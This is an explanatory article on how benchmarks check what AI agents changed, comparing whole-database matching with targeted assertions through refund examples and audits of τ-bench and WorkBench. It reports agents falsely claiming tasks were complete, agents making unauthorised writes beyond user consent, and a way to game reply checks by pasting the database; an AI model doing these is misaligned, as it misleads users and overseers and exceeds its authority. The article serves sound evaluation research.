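# Checking what an AI agent changed: whole-state comparison and targeted assertions

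## What an outcome check reads and the two ways it can be wrong

An outcome check is a program that uses the data an AI agent leaves behind to determine whether the agent did its task. Developers use these checks to score agents on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) and to compute rewards when they train agents. Researchers also call the program a verifier, evaluator, grader or oracle. The agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order, issue a refund or move a calendar entry. The model chooses a function and fills in its arguments, ordinary software runs the function and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops.

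A read is a call that only fetches information, while a write adds, changes or deletes stored data. The state of an environment is everything it stores at one moment, such as all the rows of all its database tables. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built five simulated businesses for testing agents. Their online shop has 22 tables with a total of 86 rows, and the agent there has 17 tools that read and 16 that write. A typical task takes four or five actions, so most of those rows should be unchanged when the agent finishes.

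### Why evaluators read the state and not the agent's report

An agent usually ends with a message to the user. An outcome check reads the state the agent left behind instead of trusting that message, though trusting it would be easier. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by telling the user their flight is booked, where the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

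In failed runs, the agent's final message often doesn't match the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 recorded runs of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, by models from eight families. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 45–48% of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent had told the customer that the job was done. The figure was 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also verify the state, though Advani does not infer a cause from a single domain. Of all runs, about 6% had a false report of success.

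Advani found the same thing in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps where some agents write their own verdict into a status field. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a verdict, the agent wrote "success". Those runs come from old models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

Newer models still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. Claude Fable 5 missed at least one file in 53 of 100 runs, and in 39 of those 53 it explicitly stated that the review was complete. Across all the models, 80.4% of incomplete reviews misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The task involved no database writes, so these results help in judging how far to trust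 an agent's report, but they don't measure how often refunds are missing. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in real calendar, notes and mail applications. In 95.4% of the runs that did not pass, a write to one of these applications was missing, incomplete or sent to the wrong place. A check of only the agent's final message could miss such errors.

A second language model could read the whole transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 AUROC at separating real from false successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges took confident closing language as evidence of finished work. A judge built on a late-2026 model may do better, but it would still be inferring from a transcript what a database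 query can check directly.

Comparing the agent's sequence of calls with a model answer has a different weakness, which is that it can fail an agent that reached the correct state by another path. An agent may look up the customer before or after the order, or look up the order twice, and the shop ends in the same state. Li and colleagues therefore give credit to any path that reaches the correct state, as Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) did two years earlier in *τ-bench*. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledged that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the customer's confirmation, a kind of mistake that the final state does not show.

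### Two kinds of check and two kinds of error

Once a program has access to the final state, its author can have it look at everything or at a few fields.

A whole-state comparison checks a run's entire final state, *s*, against a reference state, *s\**, that the task's author considers correct. The author can create the reference by, for instance, carrying out the task properly and saving the result. A run passes only if *s* = *s\**, so one differing value in one row is enough for it to fail.

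A targeted assertion tests one condition on fields the task is about and does not read the rest of the state. Anthropic sketches two for an agent that handles a refund. One requires the ticket's status to be "resolved", and the other requires the refund's status to be "processed". The sketch also includes graders for tone and tool calls. A check can combine any number of assertions, and it then usually passes a run only if all of them hold.

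Either kind of check can produce a false pass, accepting a run whose result is wrong, or a false fail, rejecting a run whose result is acceptable. A check free of both errors gives a positive result if and only if the agent succeeded, a property that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call outcome validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. According to their checklist for benchmark builders, the reference should include every state a successful agent could reach, to prevent false fails. To prevent false passes, the check should also cover parts of the state unrelated to the task, such as files that should stay unchanged. However, the more of the state a check reads, the more places there are where a harmless difference can cause a false fail.

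Whether an outcome is acceptable is sometimes a matter of judgment. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic calls the result a better solution for the user, but the airline might disagree.

### The requested change and everything else

A result is correct if the requested change happened and nothing else changed. In program specification, these two requirements are called the postcondition and the frame condition. Abrich (2026) applies the terms to agents in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. The idea of a frame condition goes back to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who found in 1969 that to prove one person could telephone another, they had to assume separately that people still have their telephone after looking up a number. Borgida and others took up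 the problem for software specifications in 1995.

An extra copy of a requested record also breaks the frame condition. If the user asked for one refund, a second refund is an unrequested change, even if it looks exactly like the first.

Whole-state comparison tests the postcondition and the frame condition in one step, since the reference state contains the requested change and the old values of everything else. An assertion that a refund exists tests part of the postcondition and none of the frame condition. Assertions can also test the frame condition. For a retail task about changing or refunding part of an order, Li and colleagues check the order's state, the refund, and that the agent modified no unrelated customer or item.

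### Six runs of one refund task

Suppose a shop keeps four tables: orders, refunds, customers and tickets. A customer has bought a kettle for €40 and a toaster for €25, and has opened a ticket about the kettle. The agent's task is to refund the kettle to the card used to buy it. Under the shop's rules, the agent must add a row to the refunds table, set the kettle's status in the order to "refunded" and leave a note on the ticket, in any wording. Assume that row numbers and clock times are the same in every run.

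The first check compares the whole final state with the final state of run A. The second makes a single assertion, that the refunds table contains a row for the kettle with the amount €40.

| Run | What the agent did | Acceptable? | Whole-state comparison | Assertion that the refund row exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything the task required | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| B | As in A, and changed another customer's address | No | Fail | Pass (false pass) |
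| C | As in A, with different wording in the ticket note | Yes | Fail (false fail) | Pass |
| D | As in A, but issued the refund twice | No | Fail | Pass (false pass) |
| E | Added the refund row but did not update the order status | No | Fail | Pass (false pass) |
| F | Nothing | No | Fail | Fail |

The comparison is wrong only on C. It checks the ticket note as strictly as an amount of money, so any difference in the text counts as a different state, even though nobody at the shop would care.

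The assertion wrongly passes B, D and E. It misses the damage in B because it doesn't read the affected table. In D, it reads the right table, but "a row for the kettle exists" is still true when there are two rows. In E, the work is only half done. The order still lists the kettle as if it had not been refunded, so the postcondition does not hold. Adding an assertion on the order status would catch E but not B or D. The original assertion also doesn't check the card, so it would pass a €40 refund in store credit.

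Both checks fail F only because this task calls for a change. If the kettle were non-refundable, the correct final state would be the start state, and no check that reads only the state could tell an agent that looked up the rules and refused from one that did nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench are of this kind.

Runs like D and B occur with real checks and real agents. For D, Abrich found that AppWorld's own tests pass a run that sends the same payment request twice. For B, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often such runs occur. It introduces 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with an explicit set of writes the user has authorised, and reports results for eleven models. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorised write. An agent might, for example, cancel a whole series of meetings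 when the user had named only one.

That figure is inflated by 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In these, the agent should ask a question, and any write counts as a violation. The goal condition is empty, so every run meets it. On the other 156 tasks, the share is 4.1% (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%). The designers also built a trap into every task, so ordinary office work may well produce fewer such runs. Even so, checking for unauthorised writes shows differences between models that checking the goal alone misses. Over all 201 tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

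The six refund runs show how each check can be wrong, but not how often. The error in each check's reported success rate depends on how common each kind of run is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 runs include 60 like A, 30 like C and 10 like B. The true success rate is 90%, but the comparison reports 60% and the assertion reports 100%. If there are instead 80 like A, 2 like C and 18 like B, D or E, the true rate is 82%, the comparison reports 80%, and the assertion still reports 100%. The comparison's error falls from 30 percentage points to 2, although the check itself hasn't changed. Free text in the compared tables moves an evaluation towards the first case, and an agent that makes careless extra writes moves it towards the second.

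## Comparing the whole final state with a reference

In 2024, Yao and colleagues set out a procedure for whole-state comparison in τ-bench, most of which several later benchmarks have kept. In τ-bench, a language model simulates a customer of an online shop or an airline, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent talks to this customer and works in the company's database, and a written policy sets out what the company allows. The shop's database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

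### From annotated writes to a verdict

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the start state. Every run of a task begins with an identical copy of the database.
2. Annotate the correct writes. A person lists the tool calls that change data in a correct solution, with all their arguments. Reads can stay off the list.
3. Build the reference state. A program executes the listed writes on a fresh copy of the start state and keeps the result.
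4. Run the agent on its own copy until the conversation ends.
5. Compare the agent's database with the reference state. The two must be identical.

The annotator often needs to write only a few calls, because the tools make the resulting changes, such as updating an order's status. The agent's calls go through the same tools, so if a tool stores a value in an odd way, it does so in both databases and doesn't create a difference between them.

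Hashing makes the last step quick. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. Identical data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Two different databases could share a fingerprint in principle, but with a modern hash function the chance is negligible. The program has to write both databases out in the same order first, or two databases with the same content could get different fingerprints. Comparing the fingerprints then shows whether the databases match, but not where they differ.

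Some of what a customer wants never reaches the database, such as the answer to a question about a price. τ-bench therefore adds a test of the agent's replies, and its reward is a product:

*r* = *d* × *o*

Here *d* is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference state and 0 otherwise, and *o* is 1 if the agent's replies contain every required string and 0 otherwise. A run's score is the product of the two, so it is either 1 or 0. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 airline tasks from the successor benchmark τ²-bench, keeps this product unchanged so that its scores stay comparable with the original.

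### The water-bottle return

One shop task uses both factors. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The shop's rules allow only one. Returning the bottle would give her $54.04 back and the exchange would save her $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle.

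The annotation contains a single write, a call to the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and Davis's credit card. The required strings are "54.04" and "41.64".

An agent that tells her both amounts and returns the bottle scores 1 × 1 = 1. If it returns the bottle without mentioning the $41.64, it scores 1 × 0 = 0. If it tells her both amounts but then makes the exchange, it scores 0 × 1 = 0. An agent that does everything right but also changes her address scores 0 too, even though an annotator writing tests for a water bottle return probably wouldn't have written one for the address.

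The test of the replies is much cruder than the test of the database. It only checks whether the required string appears, so an agent that swaps the two amounts still passes. Zhu and colleagues found that in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the required string is copied straight from the database. An agent could exploit the test and pass those tasks by pasting the whole database into its reply.

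### Why the task needs exactly one acceptable end state

If a task has two acceptable end states, the annotator can put only one in the reference state, and every agent that reaches the other fails. If Davis didn't want to save as much as possible, the exchange would be as good as the return, and the verdict would depend on which one the annotator happened to pick. Davis's instructions are unusually precise for a customer because they have to rule this out. The company's policy has to be just as precise, since a rule that leaves the agent a choice also allows more than one end state.

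Yao and colleagues wrote such instructions by trial and error. They let an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo attempt the task, read the conversation, and rewrote any instructions that left the outcome open. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates. If the annotator overlooked an acceptable end state, some of the failed runs probably reached it, and a person reading those runs can correct the task.

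The method finds only the alternatives that the test agent tries. A stronger model may find others later, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the loophole in the airline's policy. A low success rate is also ambiguous, because either a faulty reference state or a hard task can cause it. The page *τ-bench (airline, original)* on Princeton's agent leaderboard lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

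### Any stored difference fails the run

Whole-state comparison catches an agent's mistakes without anyone having to foresee them. The annotator describes only the correct solution, and any missing, wrong or extra write fails the run, as it did in runs B, D and E of the refund task.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested τ-bench's released scoring program without running any model. A recorded run that had passed scored 1.0 when fed to the program again. Changing one database write so that the call was still well formed but had the wrong content lowered the score to 0.0, as did replacing a required answer in the replies with a wrong one.

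Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) write in *Agent-Diff* that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent has modified unrelated data. This doesn't fit τ-bench's own definition, which requires the final database to be identical to the reference database. If an agent returns Davis's water bottle but also changes another customer's address, the reference database still has the old address, so the two differ and the reward is 0. The description in *Agent-Diff* would be right for a check that reads only Davis's order. The scoring test above corrupted a required write and did not test an unrelated change, but the reward of 0 follows from hashing the whole database.

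A smaller difference between the two benchmarks is that τ-bench's verdict doesn't separate unrequested changes from other errors, while *Agent-Diff* computes a list of what changed. In a table comparing several benchmarks, Li and colleagues rate τ-bench as having partial or indirect support for checking side effects, which seems fair.

### What leaves no trace in the database

A comparison of final states can't detect a change that the agent has undone. If the agent changes Davis's address to the wrong street, realises its mistake and restores the original address, the final database is correct. Nothing will have happened in the meantime in a simulation, but a real shop could have sent a parcel to the wrong street before the agent corrected the address.

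The comparison can't detect when an agent acts without consent either, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such cases "corrupt successes", where the agent reaches the right end state but breaks a procedure or policy on the way. The paper proposes scoring the agent's conduct separately, including whether it followed the policy and whether its statements agreed with the data it had seen. The comparison also passes an agent that looks through other customers' orders for no reason, because reading them doesn't change the state.

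Some effects also fall outside the database, such as what the agent promises in a message or an email that leaves no stored record. Even a call that looks like an ordinary database write can leave no record. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of τ²-bench for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a case in the banking tasks, where the agent has a tool for reporting a discrepancy in a customer's interest. The original code declares no table for these reports, so the call silently stores nothing.

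Inspect Evals added the table and notes that it doesn't affect the scores, because the same code builds both the expected and the actual database. This is true when the agent files the report. But if the agent leaves out a required report, the original comparison can't detect a missing row, and only the version with the table can fail the run. Using the same tools for both databases prevents false fails when a tool is faulty, but in a case like this it can also lead to a false pass.

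### When the right outcome is to change nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the checklist paper, Zhu gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. As with the non-refundable kettle, the final state is the same whether the agent checks the rules and refuses or does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues tested such a do-nothing agent, which returns only empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), while an agent based on GPT-4o that could use the tools scored 35%. In the shop, they put the share of such tasks at 6%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* later found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 shop tasks, or about 4%, because these tasks require neither a write nor a string in the replies.

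This is a false pass if the result includes the reply to the customer. The comparison is correct about the stored data, since the database is exactly as it should be, but the customer has had no answer, so the agent hasn't handled the request.

The same 35% also shows that agents can fail these tasks. The do-nothing agent passes every one of them, so an agent with a lower total must have failed some. The tasks have no required strings, so an agent can fail only by leaving the database changed. The GPT-4o agent must therefore have made changes in cases where it should have made none. The tasks do test whether an agent can avoid making changes it shouldn't, which matters to a company with a refund policy, but they can't test whether the agent knew why it should make no change.

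This result is part of the case for the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up from 17 widely used benchmarks and their own experience. The checklist has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary that co-author Daniel Kang posted. The items cover outcome validity, task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question), and how developers report their results. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

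The do-nothing agent passes without knowing any ticketing rules, which violates task validity. Its passes also violate a checklist item on comparing states, under which the correct state should be complex enough that trivial or random changes are unlikely to produce it. An unchanged database is the easiest state to produce. Under the checklist, developers should also report suitable baselines, and a do-nothing agent's score is an obvious one for a benchmark with many refusals. Readers could then see that an agent scoring 40% is only two percentage points better than one that does nothing, which scores 38%.

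### Adding checks on the reply

A refusal consists of what the agent says, so the natural addition is a better test of its replies. Barres and colleagues published τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in 2025. Its October 2025 release still scores the shop and airline tasks as τ-bench did, by multiplying the result of the database match by the result of the check for required strings. The new telecom tasks, where the simulated customer also has tools, use assertions about the environment instead.

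*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents the scoring before and after the March 2026 release, which changed the shop tasks. Of the 114 shop tasks, 112 now use a scoring method that combines the database comparison with statements about the conversation, which a language model judges true or false, but only 40 of them contain any such statements. In the other 74 shop tasks, the verdict depends entirely on the final database. The airline tasks, where the do-nothing agent did best, kept the old scoring. The March release also altered the correct writes or the customer's instructions in some tasks without changing their identifiers, so scores from the two releases aren't comparable.

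A judged statement helps only if its wording rules out the failure in question. In one τ²-bench airline task, a customer named Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The policy doesn't allow this, but he insists that another representative has already approved it. The annotation lists two reads and no writes, requires no strings, and adds one statement for a judge: "Agent should not approve the cancellation."

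That statement doesn't count toward the benchmark's own score. If it did, it would catch an agent that tells Sanchez his trip is cancelled without cancelling it, which the database comparison misses. It still wouldn't catch the do-nothing agent, because an agent that never replies hasn't approved anything. To catch that agent, the annotator would need a statement about something the agent must do, such as telling Sanchez that the policy doesn't allow the cancellation.

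Developers differ on how much a judge's answer should count. *AppSci-Bench* has a language model judge whether the agent complied with the airline's policy and records the answer, but doesn't count it in the score. Inspect Evals makes the judged statements a condition for passing the airline tasks. GPT-5 scored 58.0% there, against 62.5% on the official leaderboard. The standard error is about 7 percentage points and the number of attempts per task also differs, so we can't tell from the gap how much stricter the extra condition makes the scoring.

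The choice matters most for refusals. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used the τ²-bench airline and shop tasks to compare four ways of scoring agents, partly because so many of them call for a refusal. On those tasks, scoring the outcome and scoring the agent's behaviour give different results.

### Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox, the sandbox where Li and colleagues built their five simulated businesses, is a 2026 example of how developers use whole-state comparison. Its benchmark has 507 tasks and compares the final database from each one with a reference state made for that task.

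Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (August 2026) works through one of them, in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. In the reference state, the list contains "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", and the ticket is solved, with a note that the agent completed the modification. The guest gives the booking reference and the details only if the agent asks.

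The test has two conditions. The hash of the resulting database must equal the hash of the reference database, and a language model must answer yes to the question of whether the agent said in its reply that the preference is subject to availability. A required string would not work well for the second condition because an agent can say this in many ways. The question is narrower than whether the agent did a good job, and the answer does not determine whether the booking is correct.

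Only 30 of the 507 tasks have judged conditions of this kind, 15 in the travel business and 15 in a bank's internal IT support. Some of these conditions check that the reply doesn't reveal confidential information about a hotel. For the other 477 tasks, the content of the final message doesn't affect the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the user, and still pass. They accept this because using a judge on every task would add the judge's inconsistency to the score.

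When the databases differ, Thinkingbox reports which fields and rows don't match. In one failed run, a bank employee wanted to upgrade from read-only to write access for an admin panel. The tool returned an error because the employee already had some kind of access, but the agent told the employee that it had updated the access. The report showed 12 access records instead of the 13 in the reference state, identified the missing record, and showed five support tickets instead of six. A developer can see what went wrong from this report, but couldn't from two unequal hashes alone.

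Li and colleagues used these reports to examine 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 98.95% of them, the database didn't match the reference state, so at most about 1% failed solely for some other reason, such as the reply. A field had the wrong value in 77.6% of the failures, an expected record or effect was missing in 25.4%, and there was an extra one in 43.3%. Many runs had more than one of these errors, so many of those with an extra record or effect might also have failed a check of the requested fields alone. About 81% of the failed runs had ended normally after at least one write, so a test of only whether the agent had finished and changed something would have accepted them.

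Before accepting a task, Thinkingbox's reviewers also confirm that the task's check fails an agent that does nothing. A task can meet this requirement through a policy that makes the agent leave a record even when the customer only has a question. In one shop task, a customer asks for an update on a ticket about a parcel that the carrier has marked as delivered but that never arrived. One agent found the ticket and correctly explained that it was still open, and the customer thanked it. The agent failed because it did not put the ticket on hold, which the shop's policy requires while the carrier investigates.

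The reference state for that task even includes the time the ticket was last updated, 13:00:10 on 1 October 2025. A correct run can match that time because Thinkingbox runs its tasks at a fixed simulated time, whereas with a real clock it would almost never match.

Like Yao and colleagues, Li and colleagues had to deal with tasks that have more than one good answer. Reviewers revised or excluded a task if the policy supported conflicting outcomes, and every remaining task has a single reference state. The pass rates therefore apply to business requests with one correct resolution, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their tasks are representative of the work companies actually do.

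## When whole-state comparison rejects acceptable work

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* can be used to estimate how often τ²-bench's scoring rejects acceptable work. Two people labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 airline and shop runs, without seeing the reference or any automatic verdict. The study weighted this sample to represent all 2,160 of its runs. The labels disagreed with the benchmark's scoring in about 18% of runs. The benchmark failed runs that the annotators accepted in 11.2% of cases and passed runs that they rejected in 7.0%. The annotators accepted about 57% of all runs, so the benchmark rejected roughly one in five of the runs they found acceptable.

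This is a rough figure. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and one of the two annotators was the study's author. The annotators agreed on 84% of the runs before they discussed their differences, so some of the false fails may be their own mistakes. The benchmark's scoring also tests more than the database, so the comparison didn't cause every false fail.

### Where harmless differences come from

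In the refund example, the comparison wrongly failed only run C, where the agent had worded the ticket note differently. But that example assumed that row numbers and clock times are the same in every run. Without this assumption, almost every correct run would fail. Many databases give each new row a random identifier, so two correct refunds get different identifiers. If the database numbers its rows in sequence, an agent that creates the same two records in the opposite order swaps their numbers. Timestamps differ if one agent takes a second longer than another.

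Row order can cause a check to fail even when every row is correct. If a program reads a table into a list and compares it with the expected list position by position, it will fail an agent that booked Tuesday's meeting before Monday's when the expected list has Monday's first. Formatting can also cause false failures. The amounts 40 and 40.00 are equal but don't match when compared as text, and the number 40 doesn't match the text "40".

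Other differences are real but don't matter to the user. Two flights may tie for second-cheapest, or a customer with two credit cards may ask to pay with "the credit card". Finally, an agent may find a solution that the task's author didn't think of, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the loophole in the airline's policy.

An author can predict problems with identifiers, timestamps, row order and number formats by looking at the database before any agent has run. Ties and ambiguous requests are harder to find because they depend on the details of each task.

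### What went wrong in WorkBench

WorkBench is a useful case because two of its creators later listed its faults. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with five databases: a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. Each holds between 200 and 500 records. The agent has 26 tools and gets tasks such as emailing a colleague if the user hasn't met with them in the past week. A program generated the 690 tasks from 69 handwritten templates. Each template comes with a function that computes the correct final state of the databases, and a run passes if its final state matches. About 18% of the tasks require no change to the databases.

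As in τ-bench, any path to the correct state counts. The 2024 paper describes the correct outcome of every task as "unique and unambiguous".

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected the WorkBench benchmark and tested it on 24 models released between March 2023 and June 2026. The largest fault it describes affected 56 tasks that ask for a chart of website statistics since a given date. The website data ends on 29 November 2023, but the current date in the simulated office is 30 November. An agent could reasonably end the chart on either day, and the two charts are identical because there is no data for the 30th. However, the name of the saved file includes the chart's end date, and the reference used the 29th, so an agent that chose the 30th failed even though its chart was correct.

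In another 10 tasks, the agent had to send an email with a given text. The prompts showed each line break as "\n", the programmers' notation for one, while the reference contained real line breaks. An agent that copied the text exactly would store a backslash and an "n", and fail. Styles and Miller now consider these prompts ambiguous, since the agent couldn't know how other software would interpret the two characters.

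They also made the grading independent of order. The other corrections have less to do with how strictly the program compares states. Several fix references that were wrong, and an assertion that took its expected value from one of those references would have been wrong too.

| Correction in WorkBench | Source of the fault | Would an assertion on the requested fields also have failed correct runs? |
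|---|---|---|
| A chart may end on either of two days (56 tasks) | Exact comparison of a filename | Only if it tested the whole filename |
| Grading no longer depends on order | Exact comparison | No, if it looked for each record separately |
| Prompts show real line breaks (10 tasks) | Ambiguous prompt and exact comparison of text | Yes, if it tested the exact text |
| "Last N days" starts on the right day | Wrong reference | Yes |
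| The prompt says "less than" where the reference assumes it | Prompt and reference disagreed | Yes |
| People with no overdue tasks count when looking for the fewest | Wrong reference | Yes |
| A postponed meeting ends by 6 pm, as the prompt demands (1 task) | Wrong reference | Yes |
| A search of the project board returns up to 200 tasks, not five | The tools made some tasks unsolvable | Yes |

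In the meeting task, the user wanted to push back a meeting by two hours but also wanted no meeting to end after 6 pm. In the reference, the meeting ended at 6:30 pm, so an agent that noticed the conflict and refused would fail, while one that broke the user's rule would pass. Comparing fewer fields would not have helped, because the error was in the one field that any check of this task has to read.

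To measure the combined effect, Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both versions of the benchmark. It scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the corrected one. The eight-point gain, about 55 tasks, comes entirely from changes to the benchmark. We can't tell how much of it comes from less exact comparison, since the new version also has corrected references, clearer tool descriptions and the higher search limit.

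Faults like these distort strong agents' scores more than weak agents' scores. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the corrected tasks, failing about 16. On the old version, an agent that did everything right but always drew its charts up to the current day would have failed 56 tasks and scored at most 92%.

### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Faults are much more common among τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, of which 24 have known problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* is a leaderboard for the other 26. In the excluded tasks, some references contain values of the wrong data type, wrong passenger details or actions the airline's policy forbids. Some instructions are ambiguous, and some flights have already left. The highest accuracy among the 13 agents listed is 83.1% on the 26 clean tasks, compared with 58.8% on all 50 in *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

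Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the same 50 tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and found faults in 25. They measured how often an agent completed a task in all five attempts. Across 13 agents, the average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the average on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

The faulty tasks probably weren't all that hard, but the auditors' search method also contributes to the low figure. They started with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used a rubric to judge whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault in each failed run, and skipped runs that had passed. This method is good for finding false fails, but it can't find a task whose only fault is that it passes wrong results, so there may be more faulty tasks than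 the 25 they found.

Most of the faults would also have affected targeted assertions. In nine of the 25 tasks, the reference conflicts with the airline's policy. Based on Kirgis and colleagues' descriptions, another six have contradictory data, impossible dates or a broken tool. Only the faults in the remaining ten plausibly come from requiring one exact state. Eight of those tasks have ambiguous instructions, and in the other two a type error makes the benchmark reject correct actions.

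Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon had already audited both the airline and the shop in *SABER* (2025). They estimated that the faults limited scores to roughly 70% in the airline and 92% in the shop. They also found too little detail in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions. For example, if the simulated customer knows only to pay with "the credit card" and the agent asks which of two, the customer has to pick one. The reference contains only one of the cards, so a correct agent passes or fails by chance.

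The appendix to *SABER* has several examples of equally good results that τ-bench rejected. In one airline task, two pairs of flights tie for second-cheapest. In another, the customer can have either no checked bags or three free ones. In two shop tasks, the tool for cancelling an order requires a reason, and both "ordered by mistake" and "no longer needed" would be true, but the reference had only one of them.

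In other examples, the reference itself is wrong. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version, but the reference exchanges the item for itself. In an airline task, the reference gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking. An agent that follows the policy therefore gets a false fail, and one that issues the certificate gets a false pass.

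Some corrections in the appendix don't fix a false fail, because τ-bench compares databases and these corrections don't change the resulting database. For instance, Cuadron and colleagues object that the annotation for one shop task lists two cancellations in only one sequence, but cancelling the same two orders in either sequence gives the same database. Removing unnecessary searches and calculations from an annotation doesn't affect the database either.

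At least one correction is disputable. Raj Sanchez, the customer who insists that another representative has already approved his cancellation, also appears in the *SABER* appendix. Cuadron and colleagues add a call that cancels his trip, because they read the policy as letting the agent act on the earlier approval. In τ²-bench, the correct outcome is a refusal, so an agent that refuses passes there but fails the corrected version, and an agent that cancels does the opposite.

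Auditors also disagree about which tasks are faulty. Of the 50 tasks, Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 and Cuadron and colleagues flagged 24. Only 20 tasks were flagged by both teams, so together they flagged 29. Kirgis and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faults. The models flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including nearly all of the 25 and many that the human auditors considered sound.

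The faults can change which model looks best. On the original airline tasks, Cuadron and colleagues measured 51.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 49.3% for Qwen3-Thinking and 45.3% for GPT-5. On their corrected version, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking scored 58.5%. With only 50 tasks and three runs of each, the original order could easily be due to chance, but it is harder to explain by chance why GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen3-Thinking only 9. Part of the gain probably comes from the more detailed instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer.

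In March 2026, Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, released τ³-Bench, which includes many of Amazon's corrections and others from Anthropic and the wider community. The project's page, *tau2 bench*, reports more than 75 fixes. The fixes remove wrong actions from the references, clarify instructions, and tell the simulated customer what to do if their first request is impossible.

### Ignored fields

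A benchmark's author can keep harmless differences from failing a run by making the environment more predictable or the comparison less strict. A more predictable environment is better where possible, because the comparison stays just as strict. Li and colleagues fix the clock in Thinkingbox, so even timestamps can stay in the comparison. Identifiers can also come from a fixed sequence, though they will still depend on the order in which the agent creates records. Neither method works in a live application whose clock and identifiers the author doesn't control.

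The simplest way to loosen the comparison is to leave out the field that causes false rejections. This works well for a timestamp that nobody uses, but if the field has any meaning, the comparison will no longer catch a wrong value in it.

In the earlier kettle refund example, the shop's rules require a note on the ticket but leave the wording to the agent. In the three runs below, the agent did everything else correctly.

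| Run | Note on the ticket | Acceptable? | Note compared exactly | Note ignored | Note must not be empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | "€40 returned to the customer's card" | Yes | Fail (false fail) | Pass | Pass |
| G | "Refund declined" | No | Fail | Pass (false pass) | Pass (false pass) |
| H | None | No | Fail | Pass (false pass) | Fail |

If the comparison ignores the note, run C passes, as it should. But run G passes too, and the next employee to open the ticket will tell the customer that there is no refund. Requiring some text in the note catches run H, where the agent skipped a required step, but not G. To catch G, the check has to consider what the note means, for instance by asking a language model whether it says that the shop refunded €40. The model can make errors, but they affect only this one field.

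Identifiers need more care than notes because records use them to refer to each other. If the ticket also stores the identifier of the refund it led to, a comparison that ignores all identifiers will pass an agent that linked the ticket to another customer's refund. A safer method is to match the new refund with the one in the reference by their other fields, give both the same label, and replace each refund's identifier with that label wherever it occurs. The comparison can then detect a wrong link even though the identifiers were random.

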